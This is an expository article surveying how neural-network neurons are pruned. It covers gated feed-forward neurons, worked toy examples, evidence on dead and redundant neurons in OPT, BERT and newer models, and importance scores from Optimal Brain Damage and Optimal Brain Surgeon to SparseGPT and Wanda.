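# Pruning low-contribution neurons in large neural networks

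## Neurons, pruning and contribution

Pruning removes parts of a neural network after training. A neural network is a long series of additions and multiplications, and training sets the constants they use, called weights. A large network has billions of weights, and some affect its output far less than others. Engineers prune networks to reduce the memory and computing time they need. Researchers also prune to learn what each part does, since the damage caused by removing a part is evidence of its function. Both uses depend on an estimate of how much each part contributes, but "contribution" has several definitions, which can give different results for the same network.

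Much of the recent work concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) prunes Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model in which this vector has 1,536 entries and passes through 28 layers. Each layer adds two corrections to the vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Feed-forward layers hold about 75% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so they are an obvious place to look for savings.

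### The feed-forward neuron

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons, 8,960 per layer in the Qwen model and 250,880 in all. Neuron $j$ takes the stream vector $x$ (after a rescaling step), computes a single number from it, the activation $\phi_j(x)$, and adds that number times a fixed output vector $d_j$ back to the stream. The layer as a whole is the sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j \phi_j(x)\, d_j$$

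*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) treats each term of this sum as a separate small update. A model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons each makes 30,000 such updates for every token, and only a few of them contribute much.

Early transformers computed the activation from one input vector and a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Most current models use a gated form with two input vectors. The commonest version is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists for Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral:

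$$\phi_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. The gate vector $g_j$ therefore controls how far the neuron switches on, while the second vector, $u_j$, mostly controls the size and sign of the result. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the neuron as reading from the stream and writing to it, and note that the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. In one of their examples, the gate vector detects that a verb should come next, while $u_j$ and $d_j$ both represent the word "review". This neuron strengthens the stream's existing "review" component, whether positive or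 negative, but only where a verb is likely.

These vectors are stored in three matrices. The $g_j$ are the rows of the gate matrix, the $u_j$ are the rows of the up matrix, and the $d_j$ are the columns of the down matrix.

### A layer of four neurons

In a toy example that omits the rescaling step, the layer's stream has only two entries and its current value is $x = (2, 1)$.

| Neuron | Gate row | Up row | Down column | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | Activation | Vector added |
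|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 | (0.35, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.73 | 2 | 1.46 | (0, 2.92) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 | (2.86, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | (−0.54, 0.54) |

The four vectors add up to (2.67, 3.46), so the stream moves from (2, 1) to (4.67, 4.46).

Deleting neuron 1 means striking out the first row of the gate matrix, the first row of the up matrix and the first column of the down matrix. For the down matrix the change is

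$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now has 18 weights instead of 24, and its output is (2.32, 3.46). The stream still has two entries, so the layers before and after fit unchanged. The three pieces have to be removed together, because none of them has any effect without the other two. *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) therefore defines them as one pruning group, though it writes the matrices with rows and columns swapped. In the Qwen model, each group has 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 weights.

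### The pruning procedure

Pruning starts by giving every neuron an importance score, which is meant to predict how much the network's performance will drop if that neuron is removed. Some scores use only the weights. Others need calibration data, a sample of inputs on which to record activations or gradients, and the choice of sample affects the results. Koltcov and colleagues, who used a language-model agent to prune the Qwen model, compared two sets of neurons that each made up 20% of the model and overlapped by 80%. The model solved 70% of a group of differential equations with one set removed and 44% with the other removed. The researchers attribute the agent's better result partly to calibration on the full text of the model's own answers.

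The pruning method then ranks the neurons, either within each layer or across the whole network. This choice can determine which layers survive. In the Qwen model, activations grow about tenfold with depth, so a single ranking across layers removes mostly early neurons. At a pruning ratio of 30%, it would remove 98% of the neurons in the first four layers.

A neuron is removed if its score is at or below the threshold. In practice, people often choose the pruning ratio first, which then determines the threshold. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) aimed to remove neurons with negative scores, but it cut a fixed 5% to 35% of neurons from every layer, so it could also remove some with positive scores. The exact ratios also had to leave layer widths divisible by 128. A threshold set this way depends on the target size and may not match any natural gap between useful and useless neurons.

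*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical way to remove neurons: sort the neurons of each layer, drop the bottom 30%, and rebuild the three matrices from the rest.

Then someone has to measure the damage. For language models the usual yardstick is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. In symbols, following Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, for a text of $T$ tokens:

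$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 18 is the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Other studies measure accuracy on a task. Some measures can miss damage from pruning. The agent in *Scalpel and Brush* had to preserve BLEU, which scores how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference. In one case it removed 22% of the neurons and stayed within the BLEU limit on the development problems, but the share of correct solutions to second-order equations fell from 88% to 72%.

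Many pruning methods end with recovery finetuning, further training that regains some of the lost performance. This helps produce a useful small model, but it makes it harder to tell what the removed neurons did, because the training also changes the remaining weights.

### Whole units, single weights and ablation

Structured pruning includes the removal of whole neurons. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists attention heads (the parallel units inside attention), entries of the residual stream, and whole layers as targets. Removing a layer is simple in principle, because the layer's correction disappears and the stream passes on unchanged (*Prune, Update and Trim*, 2026).

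Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. In the toy layer, one might zero the −1 in neuron 4's down column. The neuron stays but now writes only to the first entry of the stream, and the matrix keeps its two rows and four columns. Because they can zero any weight, unstructured methods can keep good performance even when they zero a large share of the weights. According to *Prune, Update and Trim*, however, they need specialised software, give no reliable speed-up and save no memory. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, write instead that unstructured pruning is particularly effective at reducing memory. The disagreement is probably about storage. A zero in an ordinary matrix takes as much room as any other number, and only a format that skips the zeros saves space. A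 compromise is to zero two weights in every group of four, a regular pattern that some recent graphics processors can exploit.

Ablation resembles pruning but has a different purpose. An experimenter replaces a part's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, records the effect, and then restores the part. Replacing the output with zero is arithmetically the same as deleting the part, so silencing neuron 1 in the toy layer also gives (2.32, 3.46). But while pruning is meant to find neurons the network doesn't need, researchers often use ablation to find the ones it relies on. In many of these experiments, they are trying to find a circuit, a small set of parts that together carry out an identified computation.

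### Four senses of contribution

The simplest sense of contribution is a neuron's activity, the size of its activation regardless of sign. Another is how much the neuron writes, which is its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector. One of the agent's runs on the Qwen model used the average square of this quantity as its score. In the toy layer, neuron 1 is the most active of the four neurons but writes the least, because its output vector is so short. Pruning the least active neuron would therefore remove neuron 4, while pruning the one that writes the least would remove neuron 1.

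Contribution can also mean how much the network's output changes when only that neuron is removed. As an example output, suppose the first entry of the stream is the model's score for the correct next token. With all four neurons in place, that score is 4.67.

| Neuron | Activity | Length of vector written | Score after removing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52 | 0.35 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.67 |
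| 3 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 5.21 |

Neuron 2 writes the longest vector, but removing it doesn't change the score here, because the whole vector lies in the second entry of the stream. Judged by the effect of removal, neuron 2 is the one to delete. Removing neuron 4 raises the score. Researchers use all of these measures. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) compares summed activations with the change in output after removal, and with relevance propagation, which divides an output among the neurons that produced it. Chen and colleagues use three other measures of importance on image classifiers, and warn that those three are complementary and not interchangeable.

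Contribution can also mean a neuron's share of the credit when neurons interact. Suppose the toy model answers correctly whenever the score stays above 1.5. The last column of the table shows that it still answers correctly after any single neuron is removed, so by this test no neuron contributes to the correct answer. But removing neurons 1 and 3 together lowers the score to 1.46. Some of the credit belongs to the pair, and dividing it requires a rule such as the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's effect over many combinations of the others.

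Real models show the same effect on a much larger scale. Qin and colleagues picked out four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a perplexity of 17.9 on ordinary text. Silencing any one of them raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million, so a pruner who tested each neuron alone would have wrongly judged all four safe to remove.

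A milder consequence of interaction is that there can be several good choices of which neurons to drop. Koltcov and colleagues report two prunings of the Qwen model, one of 15% of the neurons and one of 12.5%, that both kept the average BLEU loss within 0.01 on two sets of problems the agent had never seen. The prunings had 86 removed neurons in common, whereas two random selections of those sizes would share about 4,700. One pruning took neurons mainly from the last layers and the other from the first. This is a preprint about one model and a narrow task, but it is evidence against treating low contribution as a fixed property of a neuron, independent of which other neurons remain.

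### What studies count as a neuron

So far, "neuron" has meant one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, with its gate row, up row and down column, but some studies use the word differently. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) count every row of every weight matrix in the transformer's layers, including attention, as a neuron. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) works only on the outputs of the gate matrix. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use the word for image filters, which are small grids of weights that an image classifier applies at every position of a picture. Their main network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 of them. Chen and colleagues explicitly call each single weight a neuron, and note that the word usually means a whole unit.

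The definitions also differ in what removing a neuron does. Zeroing a gate row sets a hidden unit's output to 0, because SiLU(0) is 0. Zeroing the matching up row has the same effect, so two rows can correspond to one unit. Zeroing a row of the down matrix removes every unit's contribution to one output coordinate. In the toy layer, zeroing the first row of the down matrix would remove everything neurons 1 and 3 write and half of what neuron 4 writes.

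Neuron totals vary with the unit each study counts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 hidden units, or 458,752 neurons in the sense used here. Eswar and colleagues count 1,376,256 rows in the same model. For Llama-3-8B, whose matrices have the same sizes, the rates published by Qin and colleagues imply about 226 million neurons. Removing 1% of the neurons would mean removing about 4,600 by the first count and more than two million by the last, so percentages from studies that use different units are hard to compare until they are converted to the same one.

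## Dead and duplicate neurons in OPT and BERT

Neurons that never activate and neurons that duplicate others both look safe to remove. Studies of language models published in 2020 and 2023 reported large numbers of both, and researchers still cite the studies as a reason to expect pruning to work. But neither study deleted neurons from a network, and the two defined "neuron" differently, so their figures can't be read directly as the share of a network that can be pruned.

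### Neurons that never fired

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of language models with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. Its neurons are of the older, ungated kind, with a single input vector $w_j$, a constant $b_j$ and ReLU:

$$\phi_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Whenever the sum is negative, the activation is exactly zero and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. The researchers could therefore record only whether each activation was zero. This let them run the study on one graphics processor, which held one layer of the model at a time. They counted a neuron as dead if it never fired in a sample of over 20 million tokens, which included Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, mathematics problems, legal texts and abstracts of medical papers.

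In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-weight model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, while the second half had essentially no dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. The exception was the model with 350 million weights, which had no dead neurons. It is also the only one that rescales the stream after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before it, so the placement of this rescaling may determine whether dead neurons appear.

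Many of the live neurons in the first half of the network responded to particular tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that one of a handful of tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather", with or without a capital letter. Its output vector makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors also made the tokens that triggered them less likely, which suggests that they help remove the current word from the residual stream. Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens. No layer of the largest model covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000.

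Other neurons responded to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals along the text. Their patterns were nearly identical but shifted relative to one another, and together they covered every position, so none of the ten was redundant.

The researchers suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough that many can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers handle a far larger set of meanings and need all their neurons. This explanation fits the pattern across layers and model sizes, but the study did not test it directly.

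### What 20 million tokens can miss

Deleting every dead neuron from OPT would not change the model's output on those 20 million tokens, but it could change its output on other text. Voita and colleagues point out that a dead neuron may be unable to fire, or may respond to something so rare that their text did not contain it.

Suppose a neuron detects a name that occurs once in every 50 million tokens. If occurrences are scattered at random, the chance that a sample of 20 million tokens contains none is $e^{-20/50}$, or about 67%, so the neuron will probably look dead. Real names cluster in a few documents, which makes them even easier for a sample to miss. But in OPT's 180 billion training tokens, the name would have appeared about 3,600 times, plausibly often enough for the model to learn a detector for it. Deleting this neuron would not change perplexity on the sample, but the model might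 handle the name worse.

Some evidence suggests that rare tokens depend on a small group of neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, studied the last feed-forward layer of several models from the older GPT-2 and Pythia families. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had an outsized influence, well above the smooth decline seen across the next neurons in the ranking. This group did not stand out on common tokens, so a ranking based on ordinary text could understate how much these neurons matter. However, the experiment doesn't show that they are idle on common text, and it excluded the very rarest tokens because the results for them were unstable.

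### Why gated models have almost no zeros

SiLU turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, such as −0.03 for an input of −5 and −0.27 for an input of −1. The activation of a gated neuron that uses SiLU is therefore almost never exactly zero, so counting inactive neurons in a model with such neurons requires choosing a cut-off.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted a neuron in a model without ReLU as dead if the output of its activation function stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. For OPT, they still required an output of exactly zero. They examined the first, middle and last layers.

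| Model | Activation function | Dead, first layer | Dead, middle layer | Dead, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU, no gate | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad attribute the low counts in the last three rows to SiLU, and the function's shape probably explains much of the effect. SiLU's output is below −0.1 for inputs between about −3.5 and −0.2, so a neuron whose input was always negative would be dead under ReLU but would count as alive here if the input ever fell in that range. The cut-off can also count an active neuron as dead, because a gate output of 0.05 becomes a sizeable activation when the second number is 40. A cut-off on the full activation would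 depend on how the weights are scaled, since multiplying a neuron's up row by 10 and dividing its down column by 10 makes the activation ten times larger without changing what the layer computes. So the near-absence of dead neurons in gated models is weak evidence that every neuron in them is useful.

Retraining with ReLU can bring back zero activations. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that about 80% of activations were zero in a model with 1.5 billion weights after fine-tuning with ReLU, but the model no longer performed competitively. A variant that also mixed SiLU and ReLU at random during training kept a high share of zeros and performed competitively. The paper also reports that many rows in one of the input matrices had less than a thousandth of the average length. A neuron with such a row outputs almost nothing on any text, which is stronger evidence that it can be removed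 than inactivity on a sample of text.

### Sparsity from one token to the next

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many neurons the gated models Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 can do without on each token, rather than how many are always silent. For each token, they kept the largest activations until their sizes added up to a chosen fraction $p$ of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then lowered $p$ to find the critical sparsity, which is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy.

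In the toy layer of the previous section, the four activations have sizes 3.52, 1.46, 2.86 and 0.54, which add up to 8.38. With $p = 0.75$, the rule keeps neurons 1 and 3, whose activations add up to 6.38, and zeroes the other two, for a sparsity of 50%. This changes the layer's output from (2.67, 3.46) to (3.21, 0), because neuron 2 has a modest activation but writes the longest vector. The accuracy test is meant to catch this kind of damage.

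Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. The level varied widely between tasks, so a cut-off tuned on one dataset may be wrong for another. In LLaDA-8B, for example, the critical sparsity for feed-forward activations averaged 68% but ranged from 51% on a pronoun resolution test to 83% on a physical common sense test. LLaDA-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3-8B but generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. Ordinary Llama models of that size reached lower sparsity levels.

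These percentages don't show how many neurons could be deleted, because the rule is applied separately to each token, and a neuron zeroed on one token may be among the largest on the next. The percentage can also be set by design. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) keeps a fixed number $k$ of a layer's $n$ neurons active, so the sparsity is always $1 - k/n$.

### Neurons that repeat each other

An exact duplicate is removable on any text, provided its twin stays. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) gives the rule for simple networks. If two neurons have the same input weights, their activations are always equal, so one can go once its output weight has been added to its twin's. In the notation for feed-forward neurons:

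$$\phi(x)\,d_1 + \phi(x)\,d_2 = \phi(x)\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

Gated neurons are duplicates only if both their gate rows and their up rows match. Deleting one twin without correcting the other's output vector removes the deleted twin's contribution to the sum. Deleting both removes their entire combined contribution, and testing each one alone may not reveal this loss, as with the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The Shapley value avoids this problem by splitting the credit equally between exact twins.

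In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for approximate duplicates in BERT and XLNet, two transformers used mostly to classify text. Their "neurons" were entries of the residual stream, not feed-forward neurons. They recorded 768 entries for each word at each of 13 points from the input to the last layer, for a total of 9,984 neurons.

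To measure what they called general redundancy, the researchers recorded these entries on about 44,000 tokens of text and calculated the correlation between every pair. They grouped correlated entries into clusters, kept one entry at random from each cluster, and trained a simple classifier on what was left. They repeated this for eleven tasks, from labelling parts of speech to judging sentiment. The number of clusters depends on how different two entries may be, measured as 1 minus their correlation (ignoring its sign). The results for BERT were:

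| Allowed difference | Entries kept | Share dropped | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,984 | 0% | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 8,072 | 19% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 51% | 88.3% |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 85% | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 659 | 93% | 72.5% |

The well-known 85% figure comes from the fourth row, where entries with a correlation of about 0.3 could share a cluster. Entries that weakly related are not duplicates in the usual sense. When the required correlation is close to 0.9, 19% of the entries are dropped. The classifiers probably did well on 15% of the entries because the information for these tasks is spread over many entries, so a modest sample contains enough of it. Dalvi and colleagues also report 92% for XLNet, but that figure averages only the four word-level tasks. Across all eleven tasks, XLNet's average is also about 85%.

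The claim that at least 92% of neurons can be removed for a given task comes from a separate experiment on task-specific redundancy. The researchers trained a classifier on all 9,984 neurons, ranked the neurons by their usefulness to it, and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that kept 97% of the accuracy. In BERT, the groups ranged from 10 neurons for recognising when two questions mean the same thing to 750 for splitting sentences into phrases. Even the largest group leaves out 92% of the neurons. The criterion allowed a small loss of accuracy, although the paper describes the removal as lossless. Accuracy on parts of speech, for example, fell from 95.7% to 94.3%.

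In both experiments, BERT still used all of its weights to compute every entry, including the ten that suffice for comparing questions. Only the classifier on top ignored most of the entries. Another step made the network itself smaller by stopping at the lowest layer that was good enough. For part-of-speech tagging, this reduced the weights in use from 110 million to 37 million. BERT ran 2.8 times faster on average on the word-level tasks but only 1.1 times faster on the sentence-level ones, which needed nearly all the layers.

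Singh and Sajjad counted pairs of feed-forward neurons in newer models that had a correlation above 0.8 on a set of yes-or-no questions. They found 907,352 pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. Close duplicates are therefore rare in Llama-2-7B, where a single layer has 11,008 neurons, or about 61 million possible pairs. The Phi-2 total is harder to interpret because one group of about 1,350 neurons that all correlate with each other could produce it.

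### Savings and evidence about function

Permanently removing neurons has an advantage over skipping them token by token for saving memory and computing time. Removal frees storage, while skipped neurons must stay available for the tokens that need them, and the model must first work out which ones to skip. Computing all the gate values takes about a third of a feed-forward layer's work, and computing the full activations takes over two thirds. Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speed-up from this kind of skipping at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times.

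*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* removed neurons both to save memory and to learn what neurons do. It measured memory use and speed after removing low-scoring neurons, and in separate runs it removed the highest-scoring ones to see whether the models depended on them. For saving memory, it hardly matters why a removal is harmless, as long as the test text resembles the text the model will process in use. The reason matters much more for learning about function, because a removal with no effect may mean that the neuron does nothing, that another neuron does the same job, or that the test text didn't require it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary the text and remove correlated neurons together.

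## Importance scores from Optimal Brain Damage to Wanda

Removing part of a network and measuring the damage is the most direct test of what that part contributes, but even a small language model has too many neurons to test one by one, let alone in combination. Importance scores estimate the damage from quantities that are easier to compute. The first scores date from the late 1980s, when a network might have a few thousand weights. Many of the scores now used on language models come from the same formulas, simplified further to make them practical to compute for larger networks.

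### Slopes and curvatures

Mozer and Smolensky published one of the earliest scores in *Skeletonization* (1989). They gave each unit a gating coefficient $\alpha$ that multiplies its output $h$, so 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it. The slope of the loss $L$ (the error that training reduces) with respect to this coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\Big|_{\alpha=1} = h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

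If the loss changed linearly as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0, removing the unit would change the loss by minus this amount. A single backward pass, which training uses to compute gradients, gives this estimate for every unit. But training tends to stop where the average gradients are close to zero, so the estimate can badly understate the damage in a well-trained network.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), used the curvature of the loss instead, and scored single weights. If each weight $u_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta u_i$, the training error $E$ changes by

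$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error along weight $i$, $h_{ii}$ is its curvature along that weight, and $h_{ij}$ measures how the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves. Together the $h$ values form a matrix called the Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues simplified the formula with three assumptions:

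- The extremal assumption is that training has reached a minimum of the error. All the slopes are then zero, and the first sum disappears.
- The diagonal assumption is that deleting several weights does as much damage as the sum of deleting each one alone. This removes the sum over pairs.
- The quadratic assumption is that the error is nearly a quadratic function of the weights, which removes the higher-order terms.

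Deleting weight $k$ means changing it from $u_k$ to 0, so $\delta u_k = -u_k$, and the score is

$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}$$

A small weight can have a high score if the error curves steeply along it. Optimal Brain Damage pruned a network of about 2,600 weights. The network's full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, but the score uses only the diagonal, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

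The network read handwritten digits from American postcodes. When the researchers deleted weights in order of score, the rise in error matched the sum of the scores until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. After that, the error rose faster than predicted because interactions between deleted weights mattered more and the remaining weights were larger. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no change in error on the training or test data. Deleting the smallest weights first did clearly more damage than using the score, and random deletion did so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

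Le Cun and colleagues also used the scores to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 weights, and found they could remove its whole second-to-last layer. Removing it multiplied the squared error by ten on the training data and raised it by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. Even an accurate estimate of the change in loss can therefore mislead if the loss differs from what the user cares about.

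### Two weights with the same job

A network with two weights shows where the diagonal assumption fails. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. Both inputs are always 1, and the correct output is 2, so the loss is

$$L = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2}{2}$$

With both weights at 1, the loss and its slopes are zero. The loss is also exactly quadratic, so only the diagonal assumption can introduce error. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, so each weight gets a score of 0.5.

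| Change | Sum of the scores | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $w_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Remove $w_1$ and reset $w_2$ to 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score is exact for a single deletion. For the double deletion, it is too low by 1 because it omits the term for the pair. Deleting $w_1$ does not increase the loss if its value is added to the remaining weight, because the two inputs are duplicates, as with the twin neurons in the previous section.

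Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, turned this remedy into a general method a few years later and named it Optimal Brain Surgeon. They kept the whole Hessian $H$. For each weight $w_q$, they calculated the adjustment $\delta w$ to all the weights that removes $w_q$ with the smallest rise in error, and used that rise as the score:

$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1} e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

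The vector $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian of the two-weight example has no inverse because its rows are identical, so Hassibi and Stork add a small constant, between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, to each diagonal entry. With $10^{-4}$, the score of $w_1$ is about 0.0001, and the adjustment lowers $w_1$ by 1 and raises $w_2$ by 0.9999. The method then recalculates the scores. With $w_1$ gone and $w_2$ close to 2, removing $w_2$ as well would increase the error by about 2, and its new score clearly shows that it should be kept.

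The formula contains the simpler methods as special cases. If the Hessian is diagonal, it reduces to the score of Optimal Brain Damage. If the Hessian's diagonal entries are also equal, the score depends only on the weight's size, and the method becomes magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first.

Hassibi and Stork found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they tried. In one test, they trained a network of nine weights to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still had zero error without retraining, while the other two networks could not relearn the task even with retraining. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes picked a good weight to delete, but only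 Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. A network this small has almost no spare capacity, so one bad deletion can ruin it, and large networks probably tolerate bad deletions better. Optimal Brain Surgeon also worked on a larger network that had learned to pronounce English text. Pruning it in rounds, with some retraining in between, cut the number of weights from 5,546 to 1,560 and also lowered the test error.

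The obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For a language model with 1.5 billion weights, it would have more than two quintillion entries.

### Cheaper scores for language models

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, avoids the full Hessian by treating each weight matrix as a separate problem. It tries to keep the matrix's output close to the original on calibration data, without regard to the loss of the whole network. If the columns of $X$ are the input vectors and $\hat{W}$ is the pruned version of $W$, the quantity to minimise is

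$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

Changing one row of $W$ by $\delta w$ adds an error of $\delta w\,XX^\top \delta w^\top$. The matrix $XX^\top$ therefore serves as the Hessian, up to a constant factor, and is the same for every row. A gate matrix in the first section's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model takes 1,536 inputs, so its $XX^\top$ has only about 2.4 million entries. SparseGPT uses $XX^\top$ to score the weights, then adjusts the remaining weights as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

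Wanda, also from 2023, simplifies SparseGPT by treating the inputs as uncorrelated. $XX^\top$ is then diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the squared lengths $\lVert X_j \rVert^2$ of the rows of $X$, each of which holds one input's values across the calibration data. This reduces the SparseGPT score to $w_{ij}^2 \lVert X_j \rVert^2$. Wanda uses the square root of this score, which ranks the weights in the same order, and does not adjust the remaining weights after pruning. Optimal Brain Damage also ignored the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, so both methods have the same weakness with correlated inputs.

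Other scores are still based on the loss of the whole network. First-order Taylor scores multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. LLM-Pruner (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) sums these scores over a group of weights that must be removed together, such as all the weights of one neuron.

| Score | Formula | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w_{ij} \rvert$ | The weights | How active the inputs are; everything after the matrix |
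| Wanda | $\lvert w_{ij} \rvert\,\lVert X_j \rVert$ | The size of each input on calibration data | Correlations between inputs; everything after the matrix |
| SparseGPT | $w_{ij}^2 \,/\, [(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}]_{jj}$ | The inputs, and an inverse for each matrix | Everything after the matrix |
| First-order Taylor | $\lvert w\,\partial L/\partial w \rvert$ | Calibration data and a backward pass | Curvature; interactions between weights |
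| LLM-Pruner, first-order form | $\sum_{w \in \text{group}} \lvert w\,\partial L/\partial w \rvert$ | Calibration data and a backward pass | Curvature; interactions between weights |

The small constant $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, as in Optimal Brain Surgeon. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the SparseGPT formula with a squared denominator, while the version in the table follows Hassibi and Stork's score.

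Magnitude pruning and Wanda can easily rank the same two weights in opposite order. A weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 10 has a Wanda score of 5, and a weight of 2 on an input with norm 1 has a score of 2. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.5 first, while Wanda would first delete the weight of 2.

The Taylor score fails completely on the two-weight example, where both slopes are zero, so both weights look free to remove. On real language models the slopes rarely vanish, partly because the calibration data differ from the training data. It also matters when the absolute value enters the calculation. Yu, An and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping* (2026), give a version for whole neurons, which averages over $N$ tokens:

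$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lvert \phi_j(x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_j(x_i)} \right\rvert$$

The expression inside the bars is the product from *Skeletonization*. Taking each token's absolute value before averaging prevents positive and negative slopes from canceling. However, it also means that a neuron whose removal would lower the loss can score as high as one whose removal would raise it.

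### The size of what a neuron writes

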